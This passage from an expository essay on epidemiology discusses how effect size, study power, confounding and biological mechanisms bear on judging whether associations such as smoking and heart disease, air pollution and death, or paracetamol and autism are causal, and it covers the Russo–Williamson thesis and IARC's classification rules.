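A study's power is its chance of detecting a real effect. Van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, proved that the lower the power, the more significant results exaggerate the effect on average. They also proved that when power is below 50%, the confidence intervals of significant results contain the true value less often than they should. In the example above, the 95% intervals of the significant studies would contain 1.2 only about two-thirds of the time. *The statistical properties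 of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) estimates the power of a typical randomised medical trial at 13%. A significant result from a trial with that power will overstate the effect by a factor of about 2.9.

Ioannidis (2008), in *Why Most Discovered True Associations Are Inflated*, simulated studies of an exposure with a true odds ratio of 1.25. These were the median results among the studies that reached significance:

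| People in each group | Median significant odds ratio |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.29 |
| 250 | 1.60 |
| 50 | 2.73 |

The analysts' choices can add to this. Ioannidis took simulated data on 250 people, which gave an odds ratio of 2.10, and reanalysed them in easily defended ways, by adjusting for another variable, excluding a few people, or reclassifying five doubtful cases of exposure. The odds ratio ranged from 1.48 to 2.88. Researchers who hope to find an effect will tend to report a number from the upper end.

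In *Empirical Evaluation of Very Large Treatment Effects of Medical Interventions*, Pereira, Horwitz and Ioannidis (2012) examined what happens to large effects when more evidence comes in. They searched 85,002 treatment comparisons in the Cochrane database, a large collection of reviews of clinical trials, for those in which at least one trial had a significant odds ratio of 5 or more. The first trial had such a result in about 10% of comparisons, and a later trial did in another 6%. These trials were small, and the typical first trial with a very large effect recorded only 18 events, such as deaths or recoveries.

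When researchers averaged in the results of other trials, 90% of the very large effects found in first trials shrank, and the median odds ratio fell from 11.88 to 4.20. Of the very large effects found in later trials, 98% shrank, and the median fell from 10.02 to 2.60. The researchers examined 500 comparisons closely. In 46 of them, the effect was still very large and highly significant after the other trials were included, and none of these concerned deaths.

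These were trials of treatments, mostly randomised, so confounding should have played little part. Observational studies of hazards have the same problem with chance, and several others. Even so, a median of 4.20 is far from 1. A very large effect in a small first trial was usually an exaggeration of a smaller real one, so it still counts as evidence. The end of the confidence interval nearer to 1 is a better guide than the estimate. For the implant lymphoma that end was 53, which chance would hardly ever produce if the true relative risk were 2.

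### Smoking, heart disease and dirty air

The higher rate of heart disease among smokers is a small effect that turned out to be real. Smokers died of heart disease at 1.7 times the rate of nonsmokers in the American study of the 1950s, but at only 1.3 times the rate among British doctors. In 1964 the Surgeon General's committee wrote that it was "not clear that the association has causal significance". According to Poole, the 1967 report said the evidence "strongly suggests" a causal link, the 1968 report said smoking "can contribute" to the disease, and reports through most of the 1970s called it a "risk factor".

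Modern estimates are somewhat higher. In a 2018 *BMJ* paper, Hackshaw and colleagues pooled 141 cohort studies and found that men who smoked 20 cigarettes a day were about twice as likely to develop coronary disease as men who had never smoked. For women, the risk was nearly three times that of women who had never smoked. Men who smoked one cigarette a day had about 1.5 times the risk of men who had never smoked.

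The effect is also much stronger in younger people than on average. In 1995, Parish and colleagues compared British heart-attack survivors with their relatives and found that smokers in their thirties and forties had about five times as many heart attacks as non-smokers of the same age. Over the age of 60, the ratio was about two. A relative risk of 5 has an E-value of 9.5, so the alternative explanations Hill suggested, poor diet and lack of exercise, are not nearly strong enough to account for the link. The risk also falls after people stop smoking, with much of the fall in the first few years. Neither fact is decisive by itself, since people who manage to stop may be healthier in other ways, but it is hard to think of one confounder that would explain both.

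Air pollution is a harder case because the relative risks are much smaller. Fine particles, those less than 2.5 micrometres across, come from engines, power stations and fires. In 1993 Dockery and colleagues published the Harvard Six Cities study, which followed about 8,000 adults for 14 to 16 years. After adjustment for smoking and other factors, the death rate in the most polluted city was 1.26 times the rate in the least polluted. Chen and Hoek, who pooled the cohort studies for the World Health Organization in 2020, found a relative risk of death of 1.08 for each additional 10 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air.

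The E-value for 1.08 is less than 1.4. Poverty could easily be a confounder of that strength, since poor people often live in dirtier air and die younger. If these cohorts were the only evidence, doubt would be reasonable.

But researchers have also compared each city with itself from day to day. Liu and colleagues did this in 2019 with data from hundreds of cities, and found that deaths rose by 0.68% when fine particles rose by 10 micrograms. That is a relative risk of only 1.0068, but a city's residents don't become poorer or take up smoking on the days when the air is bad. The remaining confounders, such as temperature and flu, do change from day to day, but researchers can measure them. Poverty might explain the cohort results and weather the daily ones, but then two separate errors would have to bias the results in the same direction. Hill gave a good deal of weight to agreement between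 studies that used quite different methods.

Dublin's 1990 ban on the sale of smoky coal provided a natural experiment. Deaths from respiratory and heart disease both fell afterwards, but deaths from heart disease had also been falling elsewhere in Ireland. When a later analysis made more allowance for trends outside Dublin, only the drop in respiratory deaths remained.

Almost everyone breathes fine particles, so the small relative risk adds up to many deaths. The World Health Organization attributes about four million a year to outdoor air pollution.

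### Why the same cause can look strong or weak

Kenneth Rothman, an American epidemiologist, proposed a model in 1976 that explains why a real cause may have a small relative risk. A disease occurs in this model when every condition in a set is present. Each condition is called a component cause, and the full set is called a sufficient cause. One set for a heart attack might include smoking, a particular gene and high blood pressure, while another might not include smoking. A person who lacks one component of a set will not get the disease through that set, however much they have of the others.

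The strength of one component therefore depends on how common the components it acts with are. Suppose the background risk of a disease is 1%, and an exposure adds 10 percentage points, but only for people who carry a certain trait.

| Share of people with the trait | Risk if unexposed | Risk if exposed | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1.1% | 1.1 |
| 10% | 1% | 2% | 2 |
| 50% | 1% | 6% | 6 |
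| Everyone | 1% | 11% | 11 |

The exposure has the same effect on a carrier in every row. A researcher would struggle to tell that effect from bias in the first population, but would have a strong case that the hazard is real in the third.

The relative risk also depends on how much disease other causes produce. If half the people carry the trait but the background risk is 10%, the exposure raises the risk to 15% and the relative risk is only 1.5. Smoking roughly fits this pattern. Lung cancer is rare in people who don't smoke, so the relative risk is large. Coronary disease has many other causes, particularly in old people, so the relative risk is small, although smoking adds more deaths from coronary disease than from lung cancer.

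Hill also warned against dismissing a slight association. He noted that few carriers of the meningococcus get meningitis from it, and that few people who work around rats' urine get Weil's disease, a bacterial infection. These examples don't quite fit his point. A carrier's absolute risk of meningococcal meningitis is low, but the relative risk is enormous because nobody gets the disease without the bacterium. In Rothman's terms, the bacterium is a component of every sufficient cause of the disease, but the other components are rare.

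The model doesn't make a small association any more likely to be real, since bias can still produce one, but researchers can use it to check. The relative risk among carriers of the trait is 11 in every row, so researchers who can identify the susceptible people may find a large effect among them even when the overall effect is small, as Parish and colleagues did with younger smokers. They need a reason for choosing the group before they test it, because testing many subgroups produces false positives just as testing many exposures does.

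### Paracetamol and autism

Paracetamol, known in the US as acetaminophen and often sold there as Tylenol, is the usual treatment for pain and fever in pregnancy. At a press conference in September 2025, the US administration named the drug as a potential cause of autism, according to *Acetaminophen Use in Pregnancy and Neurodevelopmental Outcomes* (2026). President Trump advised pregnant women not to take it.

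The largest study of the question, *Acetaminophen Use During Pregnancy and Children's Risk of Autism* (Ahlqvist and colleagues, 2024), had come out the year before. It used Swedish records on 2.48 million children, of whom 185,909 had mothers with recorded use of the drug in pregnancy. By the age of 10, 1.53% of the exposed children had an autism diagnosis, compared with 1.33% of the others, a ratio of 1.15. After the researchers adjusted for measured differences between the mothers, the hazard ratio (a relative risk that takes account of when diagnoses occur) was 1.05.

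An association this small has an E-value of about 1.3, and it has obvious possible confounders. Women take paracetamol because they have pain, fever or an infection, and any of these might affect the child. Genes may also be a confounder. *Prenatal exposure to paracetamol and risk of autism spectrum disorder* (2026) cites a study in which mothers with more of the genetic variants linked to ADHD were more likely to use the drug late in pregnancy.

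Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore compared siblings. If a woman takes paracetamol in one pregnancy but not in another, the two children still share a mother, usually a home, and on average half their genes. The small excess disappeared among siblings, where the hazard ratio for autism was 0.98, with a confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.04.

Studies in other countries have found similar results. A Danish study, described in CIDRAP's *Tylenol during pregnancy not tied to increased risk of autism in children*, found a hazard ratio of 1.03 in the whole population and 1.09 among siblings. Neither was significant, but the sibling interval (0.91 to 1.27) does not rule out a modest effect. In Hong Kong the figure among siblings was 1.00 (0.91 to 1.11), and Drug Topics' *Study Finds No Link Between Prenatal Acetaminophen Use and Autism, ADHD* (2026) reports that larger doses made no difference. CBS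 News' *No link between Tylenol use in pregnancy and autism or ADHD* describes a Japanese study of 217,000 children in which a slight increase in risk disappeared when the researchers compared siblings.

Critics have raised serious objections to these comparisons. The simplest is that the records miss most of the drug's users. About 7.5% of the Swedish mothers had recorded use, but *Paracetamol in Pregnancy: Uncertain Evidence, Certain Consequences* (2026) points out that about half of pregnant women in other studies say they take the drug. If half of the Swedish women took it, then 46% of the children counted as unexposed were exposed, and a true relative risk of 1.1 would look like 1.05.

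The problem could be worse among siblings, because a woman who takes paracetamol in one pregnancy probably takes it in others. Suppose three-quarters of the "unexposed" siblings were exposed. A true relative risk of 1.2 would then appear as 1.04, at the edge of the Swedish interval. The Danish and Hong Kong studies have a similar weakness because they relied on prescriptions, and people can buy the drug without one. This seems to be the best argument that the sibling studies are weaker evidence than headlines suggest. It means the studies could have missed an effect, but it is not evidence that the drug is harmful.

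Another objection is that siblings differ in birth order. *Maternal acetaminophen study finds no consistent link to child neurodevelopment* (epocrates, 2026) describes a Taiwanese study of two million births that found no association among siblings overall. But the exposed child had 1.75 times the rate of autism in families where only the older child was exposed, and 0.74 times the rate where only the younger one was. It is implausible that the drug causes autism in older siblings and prevents it in younger ones, which suggests that birth order biased these results.

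Something connected with birth order must be affecting the results, perhaps that parents who already have an autistic child behave differently in the next pregnancy. If birth order were the whole explanation, the two ratios should multiply to 1. For ADHD they were 1.33 and 0.75, which multiply to almost exactly 1. The autism ratios multiply to 1.3, but their confidence intervals are wide enough that the difference from 1 could be chance. So the Taiwanese result is compatible with a harmless drug, but it also shows that two large biases can cancel out and produce a reassuring average.

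A third objection is that a sibling comparison may remove part of a real effect. If the drug does harm through a process that runs in families, such as a tendency to oxidative stress, adjusting for family could hide some of that harm.

Smaller studies that measured the drug in umbilical cord blood avoid the problem of missing records, and some found much larger effects, with more than double the odds of ADHD. But *Paracetamol in Pregnancy: Reassurance Amidst Uncertainty* (2026) describes such studies as underpowered and possibly affected by selection bias, and a significant result from an underpowered study is likely to overestimate the effect. A blood sample taken at birth is also a poor measure of use in the months before.

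The reviews have mostly become more reassuring. In *The stronger the evidence, the weaker the link between prenatal acetaminophen*, Dolan (2026) describes an October 2026 review in which the associations shrank as the researchers restricted themselves to better studies, though small associations remained in some analyses. Another review that year estimated an 18% increase in the odds of autism. In *Comments on: Prenatal acetaminophen and autism*, a letter to the journal, Amorim, Delgado and colleagues (2026) replied that this result depended on a single number the reviewers had copied wrongly from one of the studies.

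The evidence doesn't justify calling paracetamol a cause of autism, but it probably can't rule out an increase in risk of a few per cent. If the Swedish figure of 1.05 were entirely causal, the drug would account for about 7 extra diagnoses per 10,000 exposed children. Pregnant women with a fever have few other drugs to choose from.

### Drawing a line

It would be convenient to have a number below which nobody need worry. People have proposed several.

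Some American courts use a relative risk (RR) of 2 as a threshold, because a plaintiff in a civil case has to show that an exposure more likely than not caused the illness. If the exposure is a real cause, the share of exposed patients whose illness it caused is (RR − 1) / RR, which exceeds one half when the relative risk exceeds 2. A federal appeals court applied this reasoning in 1995 to Bendectin, a morning sickness drug that parents blamed for birth defects.

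The rule is for deciding who should be compensated for a hazard already assumed to be real, so it can't help decide whether a hazard is real. It can also fail as a compensation rule. With a relative risk of 1.7, smoking would be responsible for 41% of smokers' coronary deaths, yet no smoker's family could win compensation. The formula also misses cases that an exposure merely brings forward. If an exposure made every heart attack happen five years early, it would harm every patient, but the lifetime relative risk would be 1 because the number of patients would be the same.

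Others prefer 3. In a 1995 article in *Science* by the journalist Gary Taubes, Marcia Angell of the *New England Journal of Medicine* said that its editors generally looked for a relative risk of at least 3, particularly if a finding was new or biologically implausible. Robert Temple of the FDA wanted 3 or 4. As a filter for surprising claims from single studies this is fairly sensible, and it would have stopped the coffee scare. As a test of whether hazards are real it does badly:

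| Association | Relative risk | Above 2? | Above 3? | Causal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicone implants and some connective-tissue diseases (2019 study) | 6 to 8 | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Three or more cups of coffee and pancreatic cancer (1981 study) | 2.7 | Yes | No | No |
| No flu vaccination and death before the flu season | 2.6 | Yes | No | No |
| Smoking and coronary death (1950s study) | 1.7 | No | No | Yes |
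| Fine particles and death, per 10 micrograms | 1.08 | No | No | Yes |

GRADE, a system that many medical organisations use to rate evidence, treats effect size more flexibly. Observational studies normally start with a low rating. A relative risk above 2 can raise it by one level, and above 5 by two, if the studies have no serious flaws that might account for the result. A small effect doesn't count as evidence against a hazard. The system still has a cutoff at 2, even though relative risks of 1.9 and 2.1 are practically the same result.

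Whether an effect passes a fixed threshold also depends on what researchers choose to compare. In Hill's figures for British doctors, the lung cancer ratio was 8 for light smokers and 32 for heavy ones. If the risk ratio for fine particles multiplied by 1.08 with every 10 micrograms, it would reach 2.2 for a difference of 100, so the same hazard could pass the courts' threshold if researchers picked a more polluted city. Ioannidis cites an examination of 379 epidemiological studies that found investigators tended to report more extreme contrasts when the underlying effect was smaller.

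The amount of bias also varies between kinds of study, and negative controls can measure it. An increase of less than 1% deserves attention when researchers compare the same city on different days, even though a relative risk of 2.7 was too small to trust when the comparison group was hospital patients with stomach trouble.

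## What a known mechanism adds, and whether one is required

When bias could explain an association, it helps to know whether the exposure has any way of causing the harm. Philosophers of medicine use "mechanism" in two senses. *Establishing Causal Claims in Medicine* (Williamson, 2019) illustrates both with the heart. A mechanism can be an organised system of parts that together produce a result, such as the muscle and valves that pump blood. It can also be a continuous process that carries an influence from one place to another, such as the electrical signal along a wire from a pacemaker to the heart. Most suspected hazards would need both. A chemical in factory air, for example, has to pass through the lungs and blood to an organ and then disturb how the cells there work.

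### From a story to evidence

Aflatoxin is a poison that moulds produce on foods such as peanuts and rice. Someone who knew only that people eat mouldy peanuts and that the liver breaks down poisons could suggest how aflatoxin might cause liver cancer. That suggestion would be correct, but an imaginative biologist could invent a similar explanation for almost any exposure and disease.

Evidence that some of a mechanism's steps occur is worth more. *Taking the Russo-Williamson thesis seriously in the social sciences* (Ghiara, 2022) describes how liver enzymes turn aflatoxin into a reactive molecule that bonds to guanine, one of the four bases of DNA. But cells repair a lot of DNA damage, so this chemistry doesn't show that people eat enough aflatoxin to get cancer from it.

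To show that a mechanism operates in people, researchers have to follow the whole chain in people, at the doses they receive. For aflatoxin, they can look for the toxin bound to guanine in the blood, as a sign of exposure, and in the liver, as a sign of early damage, and check whether the people with these traces are the ones who later get cancer. Qian and colleagues did this in Shanghai with urine samples collected from about 18,000 men before any of them had liver cancer. They reported in 1994 that men with traces of aflatoxin had 3.4 times the risk of men without. Men with both the traces and the hepatitis B virus had about 59 times the risk of men with neither.

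Nobody has yet traced a chain like this for microplastics.

### What a mechanism is useful for

A known mechanism raises the prior probability of a hazard, which is how likely people judge it to be before they consider the data on who fell ill. When IARC reviewed aristolochic acid, a substance in some Chinese herbal remedies, in 2002, there was evidence that herbs containing the acid caused cancer, but only limited evidence about the acid itself. Williamson reports that when IARC looked again some years later, it considered the hazard established. There was little new research on patients, but IARC could draw a stronger conclusion because laboratory scientists had learned much more about how the acid causes tumours.

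A result is less credible when no mechanism could explain it. In 2001 Leibovici published a randomised trial of prayer for patients with bloodstream infections. The patients had been in hospital between 1990 and 1996, and the prayers took place in 2000. Those in the prayed-for group had left hospital sooner and had shorter fevers. The result was statistically significant, but Leibovici wasn't serious, and hardly anyone would conclude that prayer works backwards in time. One explanation is that the prior probability of such an effect was so low that the trial could barely raise it. Williamson would rather say that established science leaves no room for a mechanism, because people can always argue about which prior probability to choose.

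Knowing how a disease arises also helps researchers decide which confounders to measure. Heat strains the heart, and still air allows smoke to build up, so researchers comparing deaths on clean and smoky days have to allow for the weather. Acrylonitrile, an ingredient of synthetic fibres, causes cancer in rats, and by 1987 IARC considered it a likely cause in people too, partly because studies had found an association. By 1999 further studies had suggested that smoking, an obvious confounder, probably explained the association, and IARC lowered acrylonitrile's rating.

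A mechanism can also show researchers which variables not to adjust for. If salt causes strokes by raising blood pressure, people who eat a lot of salt will have higher blood pressure and more strokes, so blood pressure will look like a confounder. But adjusting for it would remove the effect the study was supposed to measure.

A mechanism can also help to settle the direction of cause. For example, molecular evidence now counts against Fisher's suggestion that early lung cancer makes people smoke. In 1996 Denissenko and colleagues exposed human cells to the reactive form of benzo[a]pyrene, a chemical in cigarette smoke. This form bonded to p53, a gene that helps to prevent cancer, mostly at the points where smokers' lung tumours tend to have mutations. If the cancer caused the smoking, there would be no obvious reason for the mutations to occur where smoke damages the gene.

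Researchers need to know about mechanisms to judge whether a result will carry over to other people, other species or other doses. Limonene, which gives orange peel its smell, causes cancer in male rats. The damage to their kidneys depends on a protein that only male rats have, so IARC did not conclude that limonene was dangerous to people. IARC did classify benzo[a]pyrene as a human carcinogen, even though no study had measured people's exposure to it separately and compared their rates of cancer. It relied on excellent animal experiments and very good evidence that the mechanism was similar in humans.

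This reasoning depends on knowing that rats and people are alike in the relevant ways, which seems to require already knowing what the chemical does to people. The philosopher Daniel Steel's answer to this apparent circularity is to compare the two species at the steps in the mechanism where they are most likely to differ, such as how enzymes break the chemical down. If those steps match, the rest probably do too.

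The mechanism behind a hazard is easy to get wrong. DEHP, a chemical that makes plastic flexible, was known by 1982 to cause cancer in animals. In 2000 IARC lowered the chemical's cancer rating because the liver tumours in rats and mice seemed to arise by a route that doesn't matter in humans. It raised the rating again in 2011 because researchers had found other routes, including some that do matter in humans.

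One mechanism may also cancel out another. In the early twentieth century, Nikolai Anitschkow showed that feeding cholesterol to rabbits clogged their arteries, and that the process responsible also occurs in people. But rats and some other animals could eat cholesterol without clogging their arteries, which suggested that something in their bodies counteracted the process. People might have had the same protection, so Williamson thinks scientists were right not to treat the rabbit experiments as proof about human diets.

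A known mechanism can also help show whether harm at a high dose implies harm at a low one. The liver turns a little of every dose of paracetamol into a toxic by-product, which it neutralises with glutathione. An overdose uses up the glutathione, and the by-product then destroys liver cells. Liver failure after an overdose is therefore poor evidence that an ordinary dose does a small amount of the same damage.

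### The Russo–Williamson thesis

All this makes mechanisms useful, but it doesn't make them necessary. In 2007, however, the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that establishing a causal claim normally requires establishing both that the cause and effect are correlated and that a mechanism accounts for the correlation. This is called the Russo–Williamson thesis. "Correlated" here means that the association remains after researchers have allowed for every confounder they have reason to suspect.

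Shan and Williamson, in *Evidential Pluralism in the Social Sciences*, give the fullest version of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A correlation between an exposure and a disease has many possible explanations besides harm from the exposure, including reverse causation, confounding, bias and chance. Two things may also both be increasing for unrelated reasons, like the price of bread in Britain and the level of the sea at Venice.
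2. If the exposure does cause the disease, some mechanism leads from one to the other and explains the correlation. If it doesn't, something else explains the correlation.
3. So a correlation isn't enough. To establish that the exposure is the cause, researchers must also establish that there is such a mechanism.
4. A mechanism isn't enough either. The exposure may also set off other processes that cancel out the harm, and researchers need a correlation to show that it makes a difference overall.
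5. The mechanism must be able to account for the size of the correlation. If it could produce only a small part, something else must be producing most of it, and that something may well be producing all of it.

The last premise links mechanism to effect size. If a known mechanism could raise the risk of a disease by at most 5%, it gives little support to a study that finds a relative risk of 3. Such a study probably has a large bias, which leaves little reason to think that any of the excess risk is real.

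The thesis requires researchers to establish that a mechanism exists, but not to know how it works. Ghiara adds that partial evidence can be sufficient, and that evidence of both a correlation and a mechanism can still lead to a wrong conclusion. The word "normally" in the thesis allows for exceptions, such as harm caused by an absence. A patient may die because nobody gave her a drug, even though no process connects the missing drug to her death.

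The thesis is also only about when a causal claim is established. Williamson takes "established" to mean that people can be very confident of the claim and can expect later evidence not to overturn it. People can reasonably take precautions long before that if the precautions impose little burden or the harm would be severe. So someone who accepts the thesis could still agree with Hill that slight evidence can justify restricting a morning sickness drug.

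### Objections to requiring a mechanism

Hill warned that we "cannot demand" plausibility. If scientists demanded it, they could not recognise a new kind of hazard until biologists could explain it, and people would go on being exposed in the meantime. Such delays have happened more than once. They seem a decisive objection to requiring a mechanism that biologists already understand, but Williamson doesn't require that.

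The philosopher Alex Broadbent goes further than Hill. He accepts that when epidemiologists say smoking causes lung cancer, they imply that there is some mechanism, but he thinks it would be bad method to make them identify it before they draw the conclusion. There is a good case for this view, because if researchers have ruled out chance, bias, confounding and reverse causation, it is hard to see what else they need to show.

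Jeremy Howick, a philosopher who writes about medical evidence, notes that doctors accepted aspirin for pain, general anaesthetics, and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease without knowing how they worked. He thinks comparisons of treated and untreated patients were enough.

Williamson doubts some of the history, but he accepts that studies of patients can be enough by themselves. He replies that such studies can also be evidence of a mechanism. Suppose many good, independent studies agree, the effect is large, and nothing in established science counts against a mechanism. If researchers can also exclude every explanation except cause and effect, there must be a mechanism, even if nobody knows what it is. He adds that this rarely happens in practice, and suggests only one possible example among IARC's evaluations, the finding that mists of strong acids cause cancer.

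This reply relies on a distinction that Illari (2011) drew in *Mechanistic evidence* to clear up an ambiguity in the original thesis. "Mechanistic evidence" can mean a type of research, such as work on cells in a dish, or any evidence that a mechanism exists, whatever research it comes from. Illari also asked which mechanisms the evidence must be about and how much evidence is needed. She concluded that two weaker versions of the thesis were worth supporting and that the stronger ones were not. A very strong version would require laboratory research showing every step from exposure to disease, and hardly any accepted hazard would meet that standard. A weak version would require only some good reason, from any source, to think that a mechanism exists.

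The weak version is much easier to defend, but it isn't clear how much disagreement it leaves. If epidemiologists can establish that there is a mechanism by ruling out every other explanation, Broadbent and Williamson would accept many of the same conclusions. They would still differ over how often epidemiologists succeed in doing so, which probably depends on the effect size. The comparison was nearly enough by itself for Pott's chimney sweeps, but it rarely is for a relative risk of 1.2, which is where separate evidence of a mechanism can add most.

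Other critics argue that either kind of evidence can be enough. Benzo[a]pyrene seems to support them, since IARC classified it as a cause of human cancer without any study linking it to cancer in people. Williamson can reply that the animal experiments did show a correlation, and that the similarity between the species justified extending it to humans. These critics also distinguish establishing a cause from understanding it. Explaining an illness requires a mechanism, but predicting who will fall ill may not.

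Evidence-based medicine, the movement to base treatment on systematic reviews of research, has given mechanisms far less weight. One American medical school's ranking of evidence puts animal and test-tube research at the bottom, below "ideas, editorials, opinions". The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine ranks reasoning from mechanisms last. Shan and Williamson complain that GRADE leaves such research out altogether.

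Reasoning from mechanisms is ranked low for good reasons. The body is complicated, and treatments that should work often don't. A good trial measures the combined effect of every mechanism involved, including those nobody has thought of, while someone reasoning from a mechanism can allow only for the ones they know about. Howick shares many of these worries. He points out that knowledge of mechanisms is usually incomplete, that it often comes from artificial laboratory conditions, and that a drug can have opposite effects in different circumstances. But he would still count reasoning from a mechanism as evidence when the chain has no important gaps and the reasoner has considered what else might interfere.

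Williamson's best example against the ranking is a treatment for newborn babies whose lungs are too immature to supply enough oxygen. A machine adds oxygen to their blood outside the body. Early non-randomised studies suggested that this raised survival from about 20% to about 80%, and doctors understood very well why it should. Researchers still ran at least five randomised trials, and babies in the comparison groups died. Williamson thinks the earlier evidence was already enough.

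He may be right, but the mechanism was only part of that evidence. A fourfold difference in survival has an E-value of about 7.5, so only a very strong confounder could have explained it away. The example shows that a large effect and a well-understood mechanism can be convincing together, but it is weaker evidence of how much a mechanism can support a small effect.

The ranking is also less useful for suspected hazards than for treatments. Without randomised trials, researchers often have to choose between observational studies that may be biased and laboratory research that may not apply to people.

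### How IARC uses mechanisms

IARC has had to turn these arguments into a procedure. Samet, Chiu and colleagues (2019), in *The IARC Monographs*, trace the history. From 1982 IARC's experts could raise a rating because of quick laboratory tests for genetic damage. In 1991 a working group drew up rules for using mechanistic evidence to raise a rating or to lower it. Still, the experts usually considered human and animal studies of cancer first and turned to mechanisms afterwards. Since 2019 they have considered all three together. (Williamson is one of Samet's co-authors, so IARC's rules are not entirely independent support for his views.)

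The experts organise the research on mechanisms around ten "key characteristics", which scientists identified by looking at what known human carcinogens have in common. A carcinogen may have one or several of them:

1. It reacts readily with DNA and proteins, or the body turns it into something that does.
2. It damages genes.
3. It interferes with DNA repair or makes the genome unstable.
4. It changes which genes are active without changing their sequence.
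5. It causes oxidative stress, an excess of reactive molecules in cells.
6. It causes chronic inflammation.
7. It suppresses the immune system.
8. It acts on receptors, such as those for hormones.
9. It enables cells to go on dividing indefinitely.
10. It alters how cells grow, die or get nutrients.

These are properties of a substance rather than steps in a particular route to cancer, so researchers can look for them without first agreeing on how the substance might cause a tumour. But showing that a substance has one of them establishes much less than tracing the whole route, as researchers did with aflatoxin.

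IARC's experts rate the mechanistic evidence as strong, limited or inadequate. "Strong" usually means that different kinds of experiment agree, and it has nothing to do with how potent the substance is. They also record where the strong evidence comes from. It may come from people who were exposed in ordinary life, from human cells or tissues, or from other experimental systems, such as animals. They then combine it with the studies of cancer. These are the main combinations:

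| Cancer in people | Cancer in animals | Mechanistic evidence | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Not needed | Not needed | Carcinogenic (Group 1) |
| Limited or inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, in exposed people | Carcinogenic (Group 1) |
| Limited | Sufficient | Not needed | Probably carcinogenic (Group 2A) |
| Limited | Less than sufficient | Strong, from any source | Probably carcinogenic (Group 2A) |
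| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, in human cells or tissues | Probably carcinogenic (Group 2A) |
| Limited | Less than sufficient | Limited or inadequate | Possibly carcinogenic (Group 2B) |
| Inadequate | Less than sufficient | Strong, from any source | Possibly carcinogenic (Group 2B) |

The top row seems to support Broadbent, because IARC will call something a carcinogen without separate evidence of a mechanism. But human evidence is "sufficient" only if the experts have ruled out chance, bias and confounding with reasonable confidence, and Williamson would say that they have then established that a mechanism exists. Most of the substances and other exposures in Group 1 are there because of human studies, according to The Cancer Atlas' *Risk Factors*.

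Strong mechanistic evidence alone can't put anything in Group 1, and usually leads to a rating of "possibly carcinogenic". But if a substance works in the same way as known or probable carcinogens, the experts can classify it as "probably carcinogenic" on that basis. Mechanistic evidence can also lower a rating. If strong evidence shows that the tumours in animals arise by a mechanism that doesn't operate in humans, as with limonene, the experts set those tumours aside.

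In March 2026 IARC classified the flame retardant TCPP as probably carcinogenic. According to *Carcinogenicity of tris(chloropropyl) phosphate, butyraldehyde, and cumyl hydroperoxide* (2026), the classification was based on tumours in animals and strong mechanistic evidence in human cells. IARC did not need a study showing that people exposed to TCPP get more cancer.

In December the WHO's research agency also classified cannabis smoking as "probably carcinogenic". The Jerusalem Post's *Smoking weed is 'probably carcinogenic' to humans, WHO research agency says* reports limited evidence linking it to testicular cancer. Under the current rules, limited human evidence alone would normally have led to a rating of only "possibly carcinogenic", so something else must have raised it. Dunya News' *Cannabis smoking probably causes cancer, WHO research agency says* (2026) mentions evidence that cannabis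 smoke causes biological changes related to cancer.

Some critics think that the ten characteristics make it too easy to classify a substance as carcinogenic. An opinion piece from the Genetic Literacy Project (2026) attacks IARC's classification of the weedkiller atrazine as probably carcinogenic. It argues that the findings of oxidative stress, inflammation and immune suppression meant very little on their own, and that this method would classify any substance as a carcinogen.

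That is an exaggeration, because strong mechanistic evidence can usually do little by itself. IARC also warns its experts that harmless substances can cause oxidative stress, and tells them to be cautious about it unless they find other key characteristics too. But the critic has a point, because scientists drew up the list by studying carcinogens, which shows how common these properties are among dangerous substances but not among harmless ones. If 90% of carcinogens and 60% of harmless substances caused oxidative stress, finding it in a new substance would raise the odds that the substance is a carcinogen by only half. If only 5% of harmless substances caused it, the same finding would multiply the odds by 18.

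Researchers could find out by running the same tests on a set of harmless substances, much as Schuemie and colleagues did with harmless drugs. IARC has begun to examine the tests. It held a workshop to assess which laboratory measurements are good evidence of each characteristic, and DeMarini and colleagues wrote it up in 2025.

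## Plausible mechanisms that failed and real hazards without one

A nineteenth-century essayist, writing on the value and fallacy of statistics, gave as one example of an absurd association a traveller who spends a night in the steerage of an emigrant ship, catches typhus, and blames the vermin on the bodies of the sick. The traveller would have been right, because the French bacteriologist Charles Nicolle showed in 1909 that body lice carry typhus from one person to another.

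Hill used this story, among others, to explain why he would not demand plausibility. Biologists of Pott's time could neither support nor refute his claim about chimney sweeps, and twentieth-century biologists could not explain the first evidence that rubella in pregnancy harms babies. Thirty years passed between Snow's work on cholera and Robert Koch's isolation of the bacterium. Hill thought the delay made Snow's case harder to argue but not really weaker. As late as 1965, nobody had used arsenic to give an animal skin cancer, though it causes skin cancer in people.

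Hill chose cases that turned out to be real, so they can't show how often unexplained associations are real. People tend to forget the associations that turn out to be false.

### The Welsh nickel refiners

Hill's best example was a nickel refinery in South Wales with about a thousand workers and pensioners. He compared their deaths over ten years with the number expected at national death rates:

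| Cause of death, 1929–1938 | Deaths | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 16 | 1 |
| Cancer of the nasal sinuses | 11 | Less than 1 |
| All other cancers | 11 | 10 to 11 |
| Everything else | 67 | 72 |

If one death is expected, the probability of seeing 16 or more by chance is less than one in a trillion. The bottom two rows also make bias unlikely. If Hill had undercounted the workers, for example, deaths from other causes would also have looked too common. Smoking couldn't explain a ratio of 16, because it multiplies the risk of lung cancer by only nine or ten, and many men in the rest of the country smoked too. All the extra cancers were among men who worked in the chemical processes.

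Doll later found that the excess had continued. Between 1948 and 1956, 48 of the men died of lung cancer, against an expected 10, and 13 died of nasal cancer, against an expected 0.1. But no man who joined after 1923 had developed nasal cancer, and those men had no excess of lung cancer either. The refinery had made some changes in 1923, long before anyone recognised the hazard.

Nobody knew which substance was responsible, and until shortly before Hill wrote, animal experiments had provided no clue. Hill still doubted that anyone would hesitate to accept the figures as proof of "a grave industrial hazard". Even the Russo–Williamson thesis can be reconciled with this, since the figures were so hard to explain any other way. IARC now lists nickel compounds as a cause of both cancers.

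### Babies sleeping face down

Doctors reasoned from plausible mechanisms to the wrong conclusion when they advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts. *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues, 2005) traces the history of the advice.

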